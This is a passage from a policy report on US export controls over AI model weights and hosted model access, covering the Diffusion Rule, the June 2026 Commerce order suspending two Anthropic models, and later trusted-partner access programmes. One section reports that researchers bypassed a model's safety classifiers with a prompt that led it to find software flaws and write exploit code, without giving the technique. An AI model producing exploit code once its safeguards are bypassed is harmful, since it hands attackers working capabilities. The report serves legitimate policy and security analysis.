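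The Bureau listed the countries without publishing an assessment of any of them, whereas an adequacy decision sets out the Commission's findings on foreign law at length. A country left off the list could not tell which criterion it had failed, and the rule included no procedure for joining. A second list, for governments that gave the United States security assurances, was empty when the rule appeared. Countries on it would have been allowed more chips but would not have gained access to weights.

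An ordinary adequacy decision covers any recipient subject to the approved country's law, regardless of ownership, whereas under the Diffusion Rule the recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent mattered more than its address. European law also lets companies in unlisted countries receive data by signing standard contractual clauses. Under the Diffusion Rule, safeguards applied in addition to the list and could not replace it. A company from an unlisted country could pass a US security review and win approval to buy large numbers of chips, and still not be allowed to store Heron's weights in its own data centre at home.

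Adequacy decisions have twice failed in court, but a similar challenge to the American list would have been very difficult. The Bureau issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts such rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and hear comments first. The same section of the Act also excludes the usual way to challenge a federal agency in court. A company left off the list could lobby the US government or submit comments, but it had no complaint procedure like the one Max Schrems used to begin his case.

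The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before publication, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Goods already in transit that day could still travel under the old terms if they arrived by 16 June. The three sets of security conditions did not apply until 15 January 2026. For the eight months from 15 May, companies from listed countries could therefore have received weights without a licence and without the required protections. The delay gave them time to prepare their buildings, but any weights stolen in the meantime could not have been recovered.

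### The case for the rule

The Bureau argued mainly that a single leak could be permanent and impossible to contain, so it wanted to review every transfer that carried a real risk, including transfers to friendly countries.

The headquarters test also had a practical basis, because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted chips. A parent company can order a branch to hand over a file even more easily than hardware. The Bureau also expected that slowing the spread of each generation of weights would give governments and developers time to understand its risks and prepare defences. Most foreign users relied on hosted access, so they would have noticed no difference.

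These are good reasons to license transfers of weights and to look closely at who owns the recipient, but they are weaker reasons to presume that a company with strong security should be refused a licence because its head office is in Switzerland. The Bureau never explained why a Swiss parent posed a greater risk than an Italian one.

### Objections and a slow repeal

The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that both industry and US allies protested about the rule's effects. The allies' protest is easy to understand, because the list split the EU's single market by including only ten of the 27 member states, among them Germany but not Poland. Countries that were neither listed nor arms-embargoed also faced a cap on chips bought under ordinary licences. The cap was roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country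 up to the end of 2027, using the conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The Trump administration sided with industry. On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Kharon, a research company, notes that the announcement came 48 hours before exporters had to comply, and that the department called the requirements "burdensome".

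The Bureau did not issue the replacement. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau sent a new rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March. 4E091 remained in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury describes companies having to decide, based on risk, whether to comply. They were in much the same position as European exporters after Schrems I, when regulators held off enforcement without making the transfers lawful.

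In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to examine the announcement. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit each new rule to Congress before it takes effect. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, as a first step towards repeal.

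GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) rejected this argument. GAO found that Commerce had suspended licensing duties across a whole industry by telling its staff not to enforce the rule against anyone, so the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. GAO also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule would remain legally in effect until Commerce finished repealing it. So when a US export-control order took two Anthropic models offline the following month, the government already had a general licence requirement for weights that it was choosing not to enforce.

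On 19 November 2026 a new chip rule finally removed 4E091, along with most of the Diffusion Rule.

### What remains in the chip rules

The United States no longer has a classification specifically for model weights, but its chip rules still place some conditions on them. In January 2026 the Bureau stopped presuming that it should refuse sales of certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and began considering them case by case. For buyers that rent out computing power, the rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the exporter to verify that neither they nor their customers will pass on weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless the Bureau agrees. They must also keep barred parties, such as military users, from remotely using algorithms trained on the chips.

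This condition has no minimum number of training operations, so it applies to small models as well as frontier ones. It also makes no exception for publication. A Chinese laboratory that trained a model on rented H200s and then put the weights online would seem to be giving them to many undisclosed users. It is unclear how the Bureau would treat this case.

The November 2026 rule concerns remote access to chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips had been renting them in data centres elsewhere, particularly in South-East Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to stop companies getting round existing restrictions in this way. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than the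 computing power of about 750 H100s to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The headquarters test therefore remains in use, although the list of approved countries does not.

The rule does not require a licence for weights, but it may affect how people use them. According to WilmerHale's law firm alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an exporter must also consider whether a data centre's permitted customers train or provide models for companies in the restricted countries. That could bring some hosted access under a chip control, although the Diffusion Rule deliberately left hosted access unrestricted.

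The new rule has two transition periods. Chips in transit on 19 November may arrive under the old terms if the shipment is complete within 30 days, by 19 December. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

The 90-day window may be risky to use, because a data centre that applies for a licence may be giving the Bureau evidence of a past violation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the Bureau thinks an October 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of rental, although many companies had thought it legal. WilmerHale describes the Bureau's reading of that rule more narrowly, as covering cases where a restricted company buys the chips or uses more than half of a data centre's computing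 power. The Bureau wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

WilmerHale also questions whether the Bureau has the power to do all this. The Bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations. It had also supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority to remote access, but the bill has not become law.

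## The June 2026 US order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted hosted access to frontier models, which the Diffusion Rule had not done. It wrote to one company, Anthropic, and required it to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the requirement 18 days later, and no court ruled on whether it had been lawful.

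### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic considers it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive work, through the Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

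Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that in the weeks before the order, officials had considered export controls because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. They held off after Anthropic revoked the company's access.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got past Fable 5's safeguards with a prompt that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told senior officials about the findings on Thursday evening, according to Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*.

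Accounts of the next 24 hours differ. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic refused because it found the evidence weak.

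Commerce's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any transfer "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

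Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in that time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign persons inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston, and cut off Americans travelling abroad. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### What the later letters lifted

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer. It removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list includes more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept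 the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the episode, but later accounts conflict about whether Mythos 5 remained restricted. S&P Global (2026) describes a partial reversal, and National Law Review reported in July that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions. But *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes the letter as saying that a licence is "no longer required" for "the Mythos or Fable models".

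Anthropic's announcement of 30 June resolves the conflict. Anthropic confirmed that the government had lifted the controls on both models, but said it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about its other partners, including foreign ones. Foreign partners who lacked Mythos 5 in July were therefore waiting on an informal arrangement and had no licence to apply for.

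| From | Licence required for foreign persons | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | No | General public | Small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Yes, for both models | None | None |
| 26 June | Yes, except for Mythos 5 at listed organisations | None | Listed US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 30 June | No | None until the next day | Approved US organisations |
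| 1 July | No | General public | Approved US organisations, with talks on others |

The third letter was conditional on three commitments from Anthropic, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or "should circumstances change". The letter doesn't define such circumstances or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

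### "Is informed" letters

Export controls usually apply to published categories of goods, so any company can look up whether it needs a licence. With an "is informed" letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security instead tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published proposal or comment period.

The public may learn of such a letter only through its effects. The Bureau sent one to Nvidia in April 2025 about its H20 chips, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. According to National Law Review, the only public record of that letter was Nvidia's report to investors. The Anthropic letters never appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Bloomberg made the text of the first public on 16 June.

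That letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the Bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

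The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the Bureau some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to control every foreign person. The Bureau could reply that a Chinese agency can open an account through a reseller in a friendly country, as the companies accused of distillation have done. This would justify checks on users in friendly countries, but it is a weaker reason to cut off all of them, including identified employees of well-known firms.

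### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Suppose an analyst at a Toronto bank asks Heron, the invented closed-weight model, to check some code. Heron runs on a server in Oregon and sends back a paragraph of text. This exchange needs a licence under the June letter only if Heron is an item covered by export law and answering the analyst counts as sending or releasing Heron.

US export law covers "technology", which broadly means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit this definition best. But the letter named the models themselves and, according to Mayer Brown, did not identify any item they were needed to develop, produce or use. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, and according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on that exemption.

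The premise that answering a prompt transfers the model is harder to defend. The weights stay in Oregon, so nobody has sent Heron to Canada in the ordinary sense. The letter also relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This idea fits a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights, but it fits customers badly because they never see the weights or the code.

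The Bureau had explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls unless the provider also transferred technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions for years, and the Bureau still had them on its website when Lutnick sent the letter.

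Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to release, because a rival can use distillation to imitate the model without its weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The regulations exclude from deemed exports a program's object code, which is the form a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make model access one. Distillation also takes a very large number of exchanges, so the Toronto analyst's one question reveals almost nothing about Heron's weights, and the argument supports at most a limit on bulk querying.

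Rozenshtein suggests another basis for control: some answers are themselves technology. If Heron wrote working attack code for the analyst, the code would cross the border and the analyst would possess it. This argument avoids the problem of release, but it justifies controlling only dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about that.

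In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought the Bureau lacked this power. This is modest evidence, since only one chamber has passed the bill and legislators sometimes act only to remove doubt. But together with the Bureau's own opinions, it makes the letter's reading of the law look weak for ordinary customers. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but wrote this the day before the letter's text came out.

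Other legal tools had problems too. Classification 4E091 covered only model weights. US sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute, which exempts "informational materials". The Bureau's November 2026 chip rule largely avoids the question of what counts as an export, because shipments of chips plainly do.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued in the federal court in Washington, DC on 23 June. Legion, a San Jose company, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada.

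According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models. It also claimed that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (CNA, *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*), saying it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary block in the meantime.

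*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its case after the government lifted the controls. Even if the case had continued, it might not have led to a judgment, because the Act limits challenges in court. A control that lasts 18 days can end before any judge considers it. By contrast, Max Schrems's complaint about Facebook's data transfers survived for nearly ten years because the transfers continued. Commerce remains free to use the same legal interpretation again.

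### Free speech and licences for weights

The First Amendment to the US constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get official permission before they speak. This has been a problem for export controls before. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, share an encryption algorithm. He sued, and a federal district court held that both his paper and his source code were speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional.

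Whether that protection extends to weights is unsettled. People write and read source code, but nobody can read a trillion trained numbers, and one article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that the Constitution does not protect weights. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to count as speech because they are made from human expression and model it.

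It is also hard to say whose speech a model's answers are. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that a chatbot may name Paul as the best Beatle even though its user and everyone at the company that made it disagree. The article still accepts that some AI laws could violate the First Amendment.

The developer of an open-weight model resembles Bernstein most closely, because it wants to publish something and the government would be stopping it. Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells a service, so it would have needed to argue that its models' answers are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech. When American courts allow officials to license speech, they generally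 want clear criteria, a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but Rozenshtein calls it "standardless".

### Questions from the House

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to pause, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process, which they read section 4817 as requiring before the department treats something as an emerging technology.

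At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau, said the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the Bureau does not necessarily consult them before it sends an "is informed" letter. He was describing the Bureau's practice with such letters, and did not answer the members' question about section 4817, one of the two grounds for the letter.

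Kessler also said companies now knew the Bureau could limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the president's 2 June executive order. That order sets up a voluntary system for companies to show new models to the government before release, and Spencer Fane notes that it expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Companies that saw the government shut down a competitor's models may not regard the system as voluntary.

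### The security case

The government had good reasons to hurry. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a broad bypass could have given advanced hacking abilities to anyone with an account, including foreign intelligence services. Sacks said that Amazon's bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Making an ordinary rule takes months, and even a week's notice would have told attackers how long they had. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the supporting legal argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model has exactly the mix of civilian and military uses they exist to govern.

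Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that many weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, foreign spies could still get the capabilities the bypass unlocked from other models after the shutdown.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and its tests covered only what Amazon had reported, so they cannot rule out that someone would have extended the technique. But the government's testers seem to have agreed with the company about its safeguards. Kessler told the House that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses models. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

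To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

More than 125 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter objecting to the ban, Fortune (2026) reports. They objected that defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do. The order was also poorly matched to the danger, since it would have let an American criminal who knew the bypass keep using Fable 5 while barring Anthropic's foreign engineers from helping to repair it. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the government targeted foreigners mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

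Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the order. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a judge found in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. The ruling concerned a different department and did not address Lutnick's motives. But Commerce had published no threshold for when a model becomes too dangerous to offer, so it could not easily show that it would have treated another company the same way. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes a similar criticism but accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight.

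### Ninety minutes to comply

Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, whereas Ireland's regulator gave Meta five months to suspend data transfers that it had found unlawful. Ninety minutes was too short for Anthropic to do only what the order required, so it took the two models offline for Americans as well. With a few weeks, it might have checked its users' identities and kept the models running for Americans. Commerce could also have narrowed the order at no obvious risk by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees from the start, as it did two weeks later.

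A short window is still easier to defend for hosted access than for personal data. A few more months of transfers to a country with weak privacy law add gradually to an existing harm, but a few days of open access to a serious hacking tool could be disastrous. A provider can also cut off hosted access completely and later restore it, as Anthropic did on 1 July. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, every downloaded copy could have kept running despite the letter.

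The lack of an end date is harder to justify than the lack of notice. The licence requirement applied "until further notice", so Anthropic and its customers had to wait for Commerce to lift it. The EU's adequacy decisions for Britain had an expiry date, which forced the European Commission to reassess them. Commerce could have acted just as fast with a letter that expired after, say, two weeks unless the department renewed it with reasons.

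Spencer Fane advises customers to seek contract terms that provide for prompt notice, help in moving to another model, and the right to leave if a suspension lasts too long. These terms may reduce the damage, but a provider with 90 minutes to comply cannot give its customers much warning.

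## Staged release under US direction: trusted partners at home and abroad

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full weights in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Most staged releases in 2026 involve closed-weight models that American developers host themselves, so a developer can reverse a stage, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2. A model usually goes first to a few chosen organisations and then to a larger group whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The public gets it last, often in a version that refuses more requests. Before each expansion, someone must decide whether the safeguards are good enough and who gets the model next. Developers made most of these decisions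 in early 2026, but the US government has taken a growing part in them since June.

### Lists drawn up by companies

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the bank JPMorganChase, were all based in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to repair their own systems before other developers produced models equally good at hacking.

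On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements. Selecting by the number of people affected favours global software vendors. A small country's grid operator would fall far short of 100 million, even if an attack could black out the whole country.

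IDM reports that Anthropic would not name the new partners or their countries, but the Financial Times identified some of them. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) repeats the newspaper's list of 14 countries and several recipients, including Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Of those countries, all but India and Switzerland had also been on the Diffusion Rule's approved list. Glasswing partners get hosted access, not weights.

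OpenAI started a similar programme in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that US agencies had to pass the same vetting as commercial customers. (The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.) OpenAI now offers this kind of access through Daybreak, its cybersecurity product suite, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes some general models less likely to refuse defensive work such as malware analysis. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which adds specialised models for authorised attacks on their own systems.

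These programmes gave the two companies considerable power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security vendor with the model could find flaws its competitors missed, so access was also commercially valuable.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the same day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, sets out a sequence of access to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold.

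Officials first develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are over the threshold. A participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and works with officials to choose those partners. The order does not specify how long the partners should have the model before the public does.

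The order says that early access should promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. It does not require partners to be American or mention allies. Another section tells the Department of Homeland Security to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that the order could not have created one, because it cites no statute that would allow this and courts would quickly block the attempt. The shutdown of Anthropic's models ten days after the order gave developers a reason to volunteer anyway.

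By late June the government was deciding which organisations could use some models. Commerce's letter of 26 June listed those that could regain access to Mythos 5. OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 series the same day. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that, at the government's request, the company started with a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had shared with officials. OpenAI did not name the partners, but *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts their number at around 20 and describes them as government-approved.

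The restriction covered all three models in the series, although OpenAI considered one of them, Terra, only about as capable as its earlier GPT-5.5. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but objected to it as a long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". The flagship model, Sol, has since become available without special approval.

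The White House insists that the system is optional. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argues that if developers need approval for their partner lists, the government has in effect taken control of distribution without legislation or a regulatory agency. It is not publicly known how often officials have added organisations to a developer's list or removed them.

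### The August framework

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished it in early August, and White House staff went through it with selected companies on 4 August. The White House planned to give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know.

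There has been no sign of its release since. On 3 December officials met six companies to discuss a separate accord on internal safety controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes deadlines for audits and board reviews but does not mention trusted partners.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on the August meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed-weight models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the government's 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

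The framework excludes open-weight models and expressly does not restrict them after release, although officials could still have reviewed them before their developers published the weights. As it stands, a developer could avoid the framework by releasing a model more widely. The Diffusion Rule had the same gap.

The list of trusted partners is undisclosed, as are the covered models and the thresholds, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) had predicted that the framework would identify the partners. The only published criteria are the two broad purposes in the executive order. The available figures on size date from June, when more than 100 American institutions could use Mythos 5 and about 20 organisations could use GPT-5.6. It is unknown whether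 the same organisations are on the later list. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be among the most sought-after in corporate America.

### Evian and San Francisco

On Monday 15 June, three days after Anthropic's shutdown, the G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France. Representatives of several countries brought up wider access with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick around the opening dinner, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Diplomats described a plan to let select "trusted partners" use advanced American models.

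One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. If France were the partner, the French government could presumably decide which French banks needed the model most, but if the partners were companies, each bank would depend on a decision in Washington.

iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported on 18 June that the leaders had promised closer ties on AI, but neither the G7 nor the White House appears to have published terms for a scheme. When Commerce began restoring Mythos 5 eight days later, it started with American institutions. In August, Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner under the new framework. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. In an October article, Conner raised the more basic question of whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments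 at all.

Washington has been more willing to make agreements about protecting technology. On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten countries take part in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reports that the US official in charge expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign that week. Canada, France and Italy, all G7 members, were not among the signatories or the countries expected to sign.

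The signatories promise to protect technologies that would give hostile actors "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage", and to cooperate against theft and smuggling. They also promise to protect the ports, energy supplies and computer networks that AI depends on. The definition of sensitive technology quoted by VOA (2026) includes software and knowledge, which is probably broad enough to cover model weights. But none of the wording quoted by VOA or Korea JoongAng Daily mentions models by name or entitles a signatory to use one. Even if South Korea kept all its promises, its banks would still have to apply for restricted models individually.

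The declaration might still affect access later. If Washington admits whole countries as trusted partners, those that have promised to guard American technology are obvious candidates. But Pax Silica would be an awkward basis for such a list. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes complaints that the group is non-binding and its membership inconsistent, with Canada among the countries left out. Yet Canada is a Five Eyes member, and according to the Financial Times, Canadian organisations were in Glasswing.

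### How a foreign bank applies

Since 6 October, a bank in Madrid that wants to use Anthropic's Mythos models to look for weaknesses in its own systems has been able to apply to the programme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The published conditions include no nationality requirement, although Anthropic generally restricts its services by region. All three of the programme's tiers include the Mythos models, with safeguards adjusted to the work each tier allows.

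| Tier | Main uses | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and fixing flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test an organisation's defences | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 | None |

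The bank first applies through a business account, giving its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying verifies their identity. For Defense Access, the bank must also describe its security work and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the credentials its software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will need stronger authentication and will no longer be allowed to use long-lived keys. Anthropic says the Defense Access tier suits most operators of critical infrastructure.

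To have its own staff test its systems by attacking them, the bank needs Red Team Access. It must name the team's leader, show that the team is competent, and provide evidence of its security programme, such as a recognised certificate. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Because the bank is critical infrastructure, it must supply its listing in a sector registry. Everyone who uses the model must have passed a background check and work on a device the bank controls.

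The team needs Specialized Access to run test attacks on the systems that carry payments between banks, and a grid operator would need it to test its power network. The applicant has to show that it is authorised to test these systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic then reviews the application "in collaboration with the US government", but does not say what officials look for or whether they can veto an applicant. A Spanish grid operator may therefore have to tell the US government which parts of its network it plans to attack and why.

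After approval, an administrator must assign access to the right staff, and if the bank uses Mythos through a cloud provider, access starts about five business days later. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An unsuccessful applicant can reapply after seven days.

The bank must normally let Anthropic keep its data so that the company can monitor for misuse. That data could include details of unrepaired flaws, so the bank would be trusting an American company with some of its most sensitive information. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control, but that option is not yet generally available.

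The bank could also hire a security firm with approval to use Claude for customers. The firm's staff would run the model and give the bank a finished report, without showing it the model's raw output. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded access to Mythos 5's security abilities through such partners in August. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* says that OpenAI partners IBM, Cisco and Sophos will use OpenAI's models to protect their customers. Hiring such a firm may be the easiest route for a small foreign bank without its own testing team.

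If the bank prefers OpenAI, it needs approval for Daybreak Red and then a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model. OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase does not guarantee either approval. Government bodies apply through a different form.

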